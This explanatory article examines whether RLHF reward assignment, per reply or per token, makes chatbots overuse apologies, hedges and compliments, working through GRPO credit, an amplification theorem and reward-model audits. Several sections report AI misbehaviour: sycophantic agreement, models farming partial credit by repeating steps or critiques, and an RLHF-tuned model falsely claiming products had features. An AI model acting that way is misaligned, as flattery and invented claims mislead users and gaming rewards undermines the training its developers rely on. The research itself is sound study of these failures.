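# Do Token-Level Rewards Amplify Apologies, Hedges and Praise?

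## What a marker phrase is and how a reward reaches a word

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn partly from feedback. People or other programs grade a model's replies, and training makes the kinds of reply that score well more likely. Models trained this way often overuse stock phrases that apologise when nothing went wrong, hedge claims that could be stated plainly, or compliment users on ordinary questions. One possible cause is how developers assign the reward, either as one grade for the whole reply or separately for each token (the unit of text a model produces, usually a word or part of a word).

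Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the oven temperature in its recipe looks too high, and the chatbot replies, "Great catch, and I'm sorry for the mix-up! The oven should probably be at 180°C." This reply earns a high grade. The user needed the temperature, but the reply also contains a compliment, an apology and a hedge, and the grade covers the whole reply. Which of these words will the chatbot now use more often?

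### Marker phrases, verbal tics and sycophancy

A marker phrase is a word or stock phrase, such as "Great catch", "I'm sorry" or "probably", that usually accompanies a quality like warmth, courtesy or caution. A model can produce the phrase without the quality. Hedges show this most clearly. In linguistics, a hedge signals how committed a speaker is to a statement. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gives this definition and cites evidence that models' hedging words do not reliably track their internal confidence. A model may well put "probably" before an answer it would give 99 times in 100 and omit it from a guess.

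A marker phrase can be appropriate, but it becomes a verbal tic when it keeps recurring where the context gives little reason for it. *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) defines a tic in nearly the same way, as a formulaic expression that appears disproportionately often, whatever the conversation is about. In the oven reply, the apology has a reason because the model got the temperature wrong, but the same apology before an answer naming the capital of Peru would be a tic.

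"Disproportionately" needs something to compare with, and Wu and colleagues insist that the human baseline match the model's text in register and purpose. An encyclopedia article and a conversation with someone in distress follow different norms. Measured against the encyclopedia, a chatbot that comforts people will look full of tics, and so would a human counsellor. They also keep two rates apart. For a phrase *p* and *N* replies,

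$$I_p = \frac{\text{replies containing } p}{N}, \qquad U_p = \frac{\text{replies where } p \text{ is unnecessary or inappropriate}}{N}.$$

If 300 of 1,000 replies contain "I'm sorry" and readers find the apology out of place in 60 of them, then *I* is 30% and *U* is 6%. A text search can measure *I*, but people have to read the replies in context to measure *U*, the rate of the tic.

Sycophancy, by contrast, is unsupported agreement with the user, or praise and validation beyond what the user deserves. Counting phrases will not detect it, because "You're absolutely right" is fine when the user is right, and a model can abandon a correct answer under pressure without complimenting the user. To catch that kind of reversal, Wu and colleagues recommend recording the model's first answer, the user's challenge, any new evidence in the challenge and the revised answer, then separating shifts toward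 the truth from shifts away from it. For advice, evaluators should assess whether the validation had any grounds.

The April 2026 version of their own work shows how easily verbal tics and sycophancy can be confused. It ranked eight models on a composite "Verbal Tic Index", whose sycophancy component was a count of flattering openers and formulaic sympathy. It also identified overused phrases by comparing model responses with a single pool of sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, though the tasks ranged from coding to emotional support. The rankings are therefore weak evidence about both sycophancy and tics. The October version proposes a protocol for future measurement but reports no new model data.

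Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found the word applied to everything from dropping a correct fact to avoiding feedback that might hurt. Hedging can also count when it tilts an answer toward the view the user already holds. The study then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference conveyed through tone averaged 0.21, close to neutral. So, depending on the researcher, the "Great catch" in the oven reply might count as sycophancy if the user had caught nothing, while a generally soothing manner might not count at all.

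The researchers agreed more about the cause, with 88.7% of them thinking that training on human preferences is the main source of sycophancy. This is expert opinion, and it doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

### From pre-training to a reward

The model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This stage, called pre-training, sets how often the model initially uses each stock phrase. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then learns to imitate example replies, often ones that people wrote for the purpose. If those writers tended to begin with "I'm sorry, but", the model will pick that up before it receives any reward.

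Annotators then see two replies to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the "policy") writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

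The usual recipe for the reward model is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for turning paired comparisons into scores. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of reply *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that an annotator prefers the first of two replies is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two replies with equal scores each have a one-half probability of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that probability to about 73%. Training sets the scores by minimising −log σ(*r*<sub>chosen</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>) over the collected comparisons, so only the difference between the two scores matters. Suppose annotators choose the oven reply with the apology over an otherwise identical reply without it 60 times in 100. The best fit then gives the apology a steady bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points.

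The procedure doesn't record why the annotator chose one reply over another. In the standard design, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model computes the score from its internal state at the last token, so the reply gets one number with no breakdown. If the polite replies in the comparisons also happened to be the accurate ones, the reward model can learn to give polite replies higher scores.

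As one safeguard, the reinforcement learning objective usually subtracts a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures how far the policy has drifted from a frozen earlier copy of itself, and the penalty discourages the policy from becoming one that scores well only with the reward model. Lambert notes that developers of reasoning models, which train largely on problems with checkable answers, have often switched the penalty off.

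### One number for every token

The algorithm still has to turn a reply's score into changes in the probabilities of particular tokens. Two popular methods, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), begin by sampling a group of *G* replies to the same prompt and comparing them with each other. The comparison yields an advantage, which measures how much better a reply scored than a baseline. In RLOO the baseline is the average score of the other replies:

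$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

With four replies scoring 2, 1, 1 and 0, the best reply gets an advantage of 1.33 under RLOO and 1.41 under GRPO, and the worst gets −1.33 and −1.41. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the two formulas differ only by the constant factor *G*/(*G* − 1).

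Both methods then apply that one number to every token in the reply. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove this for GRPO, and the proof is short. The reward arrives only at the end of the reply, and training does not discount it for distance, so the total reward still to come is the same from the first token as from the last. The baseline is one number for the whole group. Subtract one from the other and the token's position drops out. Each token *y*<sub>t</sub> in reply *i* therefore contributes

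$$A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

to the update, where the gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters θ so as to make that token more likely, and the advantage sets the sign and size of the step. In the oven reply, "180" and "Great catch" carry the same advantage. Mishra and colleagues make the point about "irrelevant preamble and filler" in a reply that succeeds because of one good step in the middle. They set the KL penalty aside, along with GRPO's cap on the size of each update, but neither tells substance from filler.

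A low score also penalizes the good parts of a reply. *TACO*, a 2026 paper on models that use software tools, points out that under GRPO a correct tool call is penalized whenever a later call ruins the answer. Likewise, if the grader marked the oven reply down for gushing, "180" would become less likely along with the gushing words.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that uniform credit pushes a model toward learning whole templates. This would fit the spread of stock phrases, but it is still a conjecture, because they measured the structure of the gradient on school mathematics problems and did not study phrases.

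Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method that established RLHF, also receives the reward model's score only at the end of the reply, but it can give different tokens different advantages. It does this by training an additional network to estimate, at each token, how well the reply is likely to turn out.

Equal credit within a reply also does not make all filler spread, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. If every reply in the group opens with "Great catch", the updates to that opening cancel. They cancel exactly in the plain form of the method, without weighting for length, because each reply starts from the same prompt. Later in the replies, where the preceding words differ, the updates to a shared phrase cancel only roughly. A phrase becomes more likely when replies that score above the group average contain it more often than replies that score below it, even if the phrase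 did not contribute to those scores.

The same advantage changes the model more when the token was less likely. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) show in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that the size of a token's gradient scales roughly with 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave the token. For the same advantage, a token with a probability of 10% gets about ninety times the gradient of one at 99%. If the model was nearly certain to write "I'm sorry", rewarding it for doing so changes very little.

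Updates from rare tokens also change the probabilities of common ones. Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on logic puzzles. Among tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 75%, slightly fewer than half became more likely after a training step, because the updates from rarer tokens outweighed theirs. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports the same imbalance, finding that tokens with a probability below 20% alone produced a gradient about four times the size of the full one, in which contributions partly cancel. Both results come from reasoning tasks, so the exact figures may not carry over to chat, but they make it risky to infer from a positive reward alone that a common phrase will become more frequent.

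There are two main alternatives to giving every token the same number. Some methods divide the response's score among its tokens. For example, *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) puts a very high weight on "accurately" in a reply that corrects "Greek Empire" to "Ancient Greece". In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores each token that the student model writes. The survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) covers this approach.

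A model may say "Great catch" too often for several reasons, so attributing the habit to token-level reward requires checking three things. The first is whether the reward model scores compliments highly. If it does, one grade per reply is enough to make them more common. The second is how finely the reward is assigned. A method that assigns credit to individual words could reduce the undeserved credit a compliment receives, or increase it. The third is how common the phrase was before reward training began. The model may have learned the habit from the example replies, in which case it would persist as long as reward training didn't reduce it.

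## A worked example: one reward, paid in different ways

If a reward model gives extra points for compliments, training on it should produce more compliments. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how many more. Their formula uses only the total score of each reply, so dividing that score differently among the tokens does not change the increase it predicts.

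### The amplification theorem

The starting point is the usual RLHF objective, expected reward minus a KL penalty, where π is the policy and π<sub>base</sub> is the policy before training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The number β is the optimisation strength. The larger it is, the less the penalty matters and the harder training pushes toward high scores. For each prompt *x*, the best policy has a simple form:

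$$\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big].$$

The formula multiplies each reply's starting probability by an exponential weight, and *Z* rescales the results so that they sum to one. At a strength of 5, if one reply scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148.

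Now let *g* be 1 if a reply shows some behaviour, such as opening with a compliment, and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem gives the change in how often the behaviour occurs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}.$$

*Z* is always positive, so optimisation raises the behaviour exactly when the covariance is positive. In other words, among the replies the model was already writing, the ones with the compliment must tend to carry more exponential weight. When the optimisation is weak, the exponential is nearly a straight line and the change is approximately

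$$\beta\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g, r),$$

so it is enough to compare averages. The compliment spreads if replies that contain it score higher on average than replies that don't.

Under strong optimisation, replies with a lower average score can still become more common, because the exponential favours rare, very high scores. Suppose replies with a compliment usually score 0 but score 2 one time in ten, while plain replies always score 0.5. Replies with a compliment average only 0.2, so weak optimisation makes them rarer. Above a strength of about 1, the occasional score of 2 has enough weight to make them more common.

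The theorem describes the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. Still, when Shapira and colleagues tested their account on agreement with users' mistakes, the measured reward gap predicted whether that agreement would increase or decrease.

### "Great question!"

In this example, a chatbot opens 10% of its replies with "Great question!" Half of its replies are sound, with or without the opener. The reward is 1 point for a sound reply plus 0.3 for the opener. The 0.3 is a mistake in the reward because the compliment doesn't make any reply better.

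Because soundness and the opener are independent, soundness cancels out, and optimisation multiplies the odds of the opener by *e*<sup>0.3β</sup>. The odds start at 1 to 9. At a strength of 5 they grow 4.5-fold, and the best policy uses the opener about 33% of the time. At a strength of 10 they grow 20-fold, and it uses the opener about 69% of the time. The weak-optimisation formula predicts a rise of 0.027β, which is accurate at a strength of 0.1. At a strength of 5 it predicts a rise of 13.5 percentage points, but the true rise is 23.

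The result depends heavily on how often the chatbot used the opener before training. If it had used the opener in 1% of its replies, the same reward would have raised that to about 4% at a strength of 5 and 17% at a strength of 10. If it had never used the opener, it would still never use it after training. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) show this limit in practice in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded Qwen2-7B only when it produced a particular film quotation, and training raised the quotation's frequency from 3.5% to 99.9%. When they applied the same procedure to a copy they had first trained to avoid the quotation, it left the frequency at zero.

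The best policy does not depend on how the developer distributes the 1.3 points for a sound reply with the opener, because the formula contains only the total. The developer could give one score for the whole reply, assign 0.3 at "Great question!" and 1 at the answer, or put everything on the final full stop. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) states that when a method divides a score among tokens, the shares must sum to 1 in every reply. It adds that training never fully converges in practice, so a division that speeds it up can still produce a better model. For the same reason, a division can also produce a model with a worse habit.

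### The same average update, with less noise

Dividing the reward does change how quickly the opener's bonus can be distinguished from noise. Suppose the policy's only adjustable number for the opener is its log-odds. Each sampled reply then contributes an update of the advantage times 0.9 if the opener is present, or times −0.1 if it is absent. With the expected score as the baseline, we can compare broadcasting the whole score with giving the opener only its own 0.3.

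| Reply | How often | Update, whole score | Update, own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, with opener | 5% | +0.693 | +0.243 |
| Unsound, with opener | 5% | −0.207 | +0.243 |
| Sound, no opener | 45% | −0.047 | +0.003 |
| Unsound, no opener | 45% | +0.053 | +0.003 |
| Average | | +0.027 | +0.027 |

The average update is 0.027 under both schemes, which equals the covariance between the opener and the reward. But the updates vary much more under broadcasting, because it also penalizes an opener when the rest of the reply is unsound. Their standard deviation is 0.166, against 0.072 when the opener gets only its own share. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the average reaches twice its standard error after about 152 replies under broadcasting and about 29 under the finer scheme.

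So with finer credit, the model picks up a mistaken bonus about five times sooner, but only because there is less noise. A developer who averages over many thousands of replies at each step would get the same upward push on the opener either way.

Finer credit also helps the model learn soundness, but only slightly in this example, because a 0.3 bonus adds little noise to a 1-point reward. Even broadcasting makes the value of soundness clear almost at once. Finer credit helps more with longer answers. If the answer had eleven independent steps, each right half the time and each worth a point, broadcasting would need about 40 replies to make the credit for any one step as clear as a single reply would if each step received its own point.

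*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same decomposition for GRPO. The credit a token receives is its own contribution plus the contributions of every other token, and in a long solution the other tokens' contributions can be far larger. Li, Kang and colleagues gave more weight to tokens that affected the model's final answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then averaged 53.7 on mathematics benchmarks, against 51.3 for ordinary GRPO, and training reached higher rewards in fewer steps. With random weights the average was 51.1, so the gain came from weighting the right tokens. However, the reward in this case was for a correct answer, and a method that finds the tokens responsible for a score will find them just as well when the score is mistaken.

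### Where the marker sits

If we remove the bonus, only soundness earns reward. If we also move the compliment to the end of the reply, it can't affect the reward, because the answer is already sound or unsound when the model writes it. Broadcasting still rewards the compliment after sound answers and penalises it after unsound ones, but for any given answer these updates average to zero, so they add noise without bias. Each update has a standard deviation of 0.15, so an average over 100 replies would typically be off by 0.015, more than half the push that the 0.3 bonus produced. A closing phrase could therefore become more common in one training run and less common in another by chance.

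A closing phrase can become more common even if the model is no more likely than before to add it to a given answer. Suppose the model ends 30% of its sound replies with "Hope this helps!" but only 10% of its unsound ones. Before training, half its replies are sound, so the phrase appears in 20% of replies overall. As training makes nearly all its replies sound, that figure approaches 30%. A researcher who counted phrases before and after training would see an increase of about 50% and might well blame the reward.

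A marker that comes before the substance can affect it, because the model conditions each token on the earlier ones. Suppose replies that open with "Great question!" are sound 60% of the time and other replies 50%, perhaps because the model learned the opener from texts in which a careful answer followed. The opener then deserves some credit, and broadcasting gives it the right amount on average, an update of 0.009. A scheme that rewarded the opener only for its own merits would give it no credit and miss this effect.

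Even at unlimited strength, the best policy in this case uses the opener in only 11.8% of replies, which is its share among the sound replies at the start. The increase stops there because, once almost every reply is sound, the opener no longer helps predict whether a reply is sound. An actual bonus for the opener has no such limit and can push its share toward 100%.

A finer scheme can credit the opener correctly if it estimates, after each token, how likely the reply is to end well. Writing "Great question!" raises the chance that the reply will be sound from 51% to 60%, so the opener gets 0.09 of credit, and the average update is again 0.009. But a model has to make the estimate, and if it has mostly seen compliments on easy questions, it may credit the compliment with success that came from the easiness of the question. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar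 warning about models that score the steps of an argument: if they reward steps that merely look plausible, the policy can learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Finer credit here reduces noise, but it also introduces a second set of scores, which can have biases of its own.

### When the parts do not add up

So far the parts have always added up to the reply's score. Suppose instead that a developer adds 0.3 to the score for every apology. An unsound reply with five apologies then scores 1.5, which beats the 1 point for a sound answer with none. A sound answer with five apologies scores 2.5, so the model need not give up soundness unless soundness and apologies compete for space. But the reward sets no limit on apologies, so the model always gains by adding another if the rest of the answer stays the same.

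This fault comes from changing the total reward, and therefore what the reward favours. It is easy to make when assigning points by token, but it would also appear if the developer counted the apologies, multiplied the count by 0.3 and gave the result as one score at the end.

Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem long before language models. Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to guide a learner toward a distant goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalise riding away from it. The cyclist rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres and collected the reward on each lap.

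Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which additions are safe. Assign each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, and pay for a move from *s* to *s*′ the change in potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Any policy that is best with this addition is also best without it. With no discounting, the cyclist who completes a lap loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of addition can make a worse policy optimal, unless one knows more about the task.

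In text, the state is everything written so far, and a model never returns to an earlier state. With γ normally set to 1, any set of token rewards can therefore be written as changes in a potential, namely the running total of those rewards. The theorem then requires only that the potential return to zero when the reply ends. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses this construction for conversations. Earlier turns receive intermediate credit, and the final turn receives the conversation's score minus the credit already given. In the apology example, each apology would earn 0.3 when written, and the last token would carry a deduction of 1.5.

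The deduction works only if the training algorithm counts it against the apologies, as it will if it credits each token with all the reward that follows. If it credits each token only with its own reward, it will keep encouraging apologies and penalise the final full stop. The theorem also assumes a fixed potential, and *Length Value Model* (2026) notes that the guarantee no longer applies directly if developers update the potential along with the policy.

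Clay and colleagues report that language models trained on partial credit often try to "farm" it by repeating early steps of a solution, the equivalent of riding in circles. They give no figures for how often this happens, but they designed their own reward to prevent it. On a single competition problem, a judge model checked for five milestones worth 0.6 points in total, against 1 for the correct answer, and subtracted 0.3 if the reasoning went in loops. After training with this partial credit, the model solved the problem 92% of the time, compared with 10% when only a correct final answer counted. The judge scored each attempt as a whole, so in this setting any incentive to repeat steps would have come from the partial credit itself, not from token-level rewards.

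*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) tracked training with two existing kinds of reward model that score individual reasoning steps, and found that the reward climbed quickly while the text became repetitive and accuracy fell. Tying each step's reward closely to the final outcome prevented this. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained partly on how closely its critiques matched human ones. Late in training, the model repeated the same critique. Its critique score rose while its score for reaching the right verdict declined. The researchers then instructed the judge to check for repeated arguments first.

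Rewarding correct achievements more often doesn't remove the incentive. *T1* (2026), on agents that work in a computer's command line, warns that rewarding each passed test can encourage longer runs just to pass more tests. One remedy is to average the rewards instead of adding them, as *rePIRL* (2026) does when training its reward model. Averaging removes the advantage of length, but if a developer rewarded the policy that way, a very short reply containing only apologies would have the highest average.

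### How much the KL penalty restrains

The KL penalty is what keeps the opener at 33% or 69% in the example. Without it, the best policy would say "Great question!" every time, because 0.3 points is better than none. The penalty slows every departure from the starting policy, however, including the useful ones:

| Optimisation strength β | Replies with the opener | Sound replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 50% |
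| 1 | 13% | 73% |
| 5 | 33% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 98% | over 99.9% |

A penalty strong enough to hold the opener at 13% also leaves more than a quarter of replies unsound. At a strength of 5, soundness can barely improve any further, and more optimisation almost exclusively adds compliments. A small mistaken bonus can therefore have little noticeable effect while training is improving replies the most, then cause most of the change afterwards.

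The penalty is better at suppressing behaviour that was very rare to begin with, up to a point. Suppose one reply in a million contained five apologies, all others contained none, and each apology added 0.3 points to the reward. At a strength of 5, the extra 1.5 points would multiply the odds of such replies by about 1,800, bringing them to only 0.2% of the total. At a strength of 10, their odds would rise by a factor of more than three million, and they would make up 77%.

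A penalty on the behaviour itself would be more precise. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest deduction that stops optimisation from increasing a behaviour:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> are the average exponential weights of replies with and without it. For "Great question!" this comes to exactly 0.3 at every strength, which removes the mistaken bonus and leaves the reward for soundness alone. The developer needs a reliable way to detect the behaviour, though, and a text search cannot tell a tic from a warranted apology.

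## Which words reward models favour, and what that does to hedges

The 0.3-point bonus for "Great question!" was only an assumption. A real reward model is a network with billions of parameters, and it contains no list of how each word affects the score. To find out, researchers have to give it different texts and see how the score changes.

### Scoring every possible one-word reply

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma each scored about 256,000 replies, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 about 128,000.

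One small Gemma-based reward model gave some of its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity", "wonder", "HOPE" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. Its lowest scores went to slurs, profanities and words for violence. A Llama-based model from the same developer gave "freedom" its highest score, and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code. Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appeared mostly in rejected replies during training. If so, a word's score can depend on the replies it appeared in, much as an apology can be rewarded because it accompanies accurate answers.

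The models' rankings of more than 7,000 people, things and concepts often differed. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.55, where 1 would mean an identical order. The average correlation with the votes of internet users was only 0.29. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. Training the same policy against different reward models could therefore produce different verbal tics.

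Most of the models were also more sensitive to degrees of positive feeling than of negative feeling. Christian and colleagues took a standard word list that rates sentiment from −5 to 5 and fitted separate lines to the positive and negative words. In eight of the ten models, one step up the scale raised the score more among positive words than among negative ones. If this carried over to full replies, replacing "good" with "wonderful" would raise the score more than replacing "horrific" with "bad".

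However, the question asked for something positive, so much of the effect may arise because strongly positive words are good answers to it. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, the asymmetry reversed on average, though only five models showed the reversal individually. A few tokens scored well under both "best" and "worst", including "depends", which is close to a hedge.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, this held in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suggest that the reward model inherits this preference from the language model it is built on. A phrase that was common in pre-training might then start with a higher probability and also receive a small reward bonus, and the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the two effects.

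A one-token test can't show how any of these words would affect a full reply. Chatbots rarely answer with a single token, so the test text is unlike most of the reward model's training data. A word's score also depends heavily on the surrounding text. In the small Gemma-based model, "LOVE" alone scored about 4.6, but "\*\*LOVE\*\*", with the asterisks that usually mark bold type, scored about 9.0. When Christian and colleagues used a search program to build longer replies by swapping tokens, one of the best results was a barely grammatical string ending in "Cheers friend!" The amplification theorem covers only replies that the policy was already writing, and a chatbot would almost never write this one.

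### Finding the features that move a score

Researchers can also look inside the reward model. At each layer, the network represents each token in its context as a list of numbers, about 4,000 of them in a model with 7 billion parameters. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the list *h* as a sum of patterns:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j.$$

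Each *d*<sub>j</sub> is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and *f*<sub>j</sub> is how strongly it is active. Training forces nearly all the *f*<sub>j</sub> to be zero for any one token, which tends to produce features that people can interpret. A researcher reads the texts that activate a feature and guesses what it represents. The researcher can then set that feature to zero and run the reward model again to measure how much it contributed to the score.

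The blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes this procedure on a reward model based on GPT-J, an older open model. Each layer had 32,000 features, too many to remove one at a time, so the author estimated all their effects from gradients and then tested the top 300 directly. One group of features responded to thanks and to the reply "No problem!" Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to "France's capital is Paris." raised the score without improving the answer. Removing the features eliminated much of the gain, but not all of it for this wording of the answer. The same model favoured replies that told the user "You're right" and admitted being wrong. In the comments, the author calls this reward model "pretty bad", so a better one might not share these faults.

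That method tests causes, but on a handful of short prompts. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, instead looked for patterns across 160,800 comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment, then fitted the regression

$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i.$$

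Here *r*(*t*<sub>i</sub>) is the score of a text, *t*<sub>i</sub>(τ) is 1 if the text has feature τ and 0 if it doesn't, α<sub>i</sub> accounts for the effect of the prompt, and ε<sub>i</sub> is the residual. The coefficient β<sub>τ</sub> estimates how many points the feature adds to the score when the other labelled features stay the same.

The audit compared two versions of an open reward model, one trained without Anthropic's comparisons and one trained with them. The version trained without them already favoured eloquent writing, and training on these human preferences reduced the coefficient for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. These estimates depend on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, and if eloquent replies share a trait that it did not label, the regression will attribute that trait's effect to eloquence. Even after training on the comparisons,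 the model gave the rejected reply a higher score in 26% of the pairs, so its scores are an imperfect measure of what annotators preferred.

### Testing for dependence on style

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that reward models don't mostly respond to surface wording, although the evidence so far might suggest they do. In each of the benchmark's 2,830 pairs of replies, one reply meets a particular user's needs and the other is written to avoid them while remaining accurate and fluent. The researchers had a language model rewrite every reply with new vocabulary and sentence structure but the same meaning. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. If the models had relied on stock wording, their accuracy should have dropped more.

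Ma and colleagues also trained two simple classifiers on style alone. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used reply length, the number and average length of sentences, variety of vocabulary and density of punctuation. These classifiers picked the better reply 61% to 65% of the time, depending on the topic, which the researchers take as a sign that style alone cannot solve the task. But the six reward models averaged only 60% to 68% on the original replies, so the classifiers did about as well as several of them. The classifiers had the advantage of training on part of the benchmark, but style could still explain much of how the reward models chose between replies.

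A reward model that gives a bonus to marker phrases could also pass the paraphrase test. The same language model wrote both replies in each pair, so both may contain a compliment, in which case the bonus cancels out. A faithful paraphrase also keeps the compliment, turning "Great question!" into "What an excellent thing to ask!" The test is good evidence that these reward models don't depend on exact wording to tell which reply suits the user, but it doesn't show whether they favour compliments or hedges in general.

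### Why annotators might mark hedges down

Early studies found that human feedback discourages hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the comparisons that developers use for training and found that annotators were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. They identified RLHF as a key contributor to overconfidence.

Another of their experiments suggests a reason for the bias. Participants saw difficult questions about capital cities and the start of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's", and decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer later. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when it sounded certain or simply stated an answer, but chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it sounded unsure. A hedge thus makes an answer less immediately useful, so an annotator might mark the answer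 down even if the hedge is honest.

Zhou and colleagues also tested nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models in 2023. When the prompts asked for reasoning or a statement of certainty, 20% of responses expressed confidence and 14% expressed doubt. The confident answers were wrong 47% of the time.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) traced part of the models' overconfidence to the reward models used for PPO, which gave higher scores to replies that stated high confidence, regardless of the quality of the answer. The study tried two remedies. One included explicit confidence scores in the reward model's training data, so that the model could learn when confidence was justified. The other adjusted each reward during PPO by comparing it with a running average of past rewards. Both brought stated confidence closer to accuracy, with performance comparable to ordinary PPO.

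The GPT-J reward model shows the same tendency. According to *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, removing a feature for "I don't know" raised the score of one reply from 4.79 to 6.02. A commenter then searched Anthropic's training comparisons for the phrase and found it only in the preferred reply in 165 pairs and only in the rejected reply in 230.

If we apply the Bradley-Terry formula to these counts and assume that the replies were otherwise equal, "I don't know" lowers a reply's reward by ln(230/165), or about a third of a point. At an optimisation strength of 5, that penalty would reduce the share of replies containing the phrase from 10% to about 2%. But the replies were probably not otherwise equal. A reply with "I don't know" may also lack an answer, and annotators could have been penalising the missing answer instead of the admission.

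### How RLHF can also add hedges

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that a different kind of hedging became more common in Llama models after RLHF that rewarded user satisfaction. In one test, the models advised shoppers in a simulated marketplace, and another language model judged whether each reply contained "weasel words", vague qualifiers such as "many experts say" that avoid a firm statement. Weasel words increased by 26.8% in the marketplace and by about 10% in two other tests.

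The size of the increase is uncertain because people find weasel words hard to identify. Human raters' agreement on the various kinds of misleading language was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge model matched the majority of raters 70% to 90% of the time.

The same study found that RLHF made another kind of hedge much less common. When the product information didn't show whether an item had the feature a shopper wanted, Llama-3-8B answered that this was unknown 62.3% of the time before RLHF and 9.7% of the time after. It answered that the item had the feature in 84.5% of these cases after RLHF, up from 20.9%.

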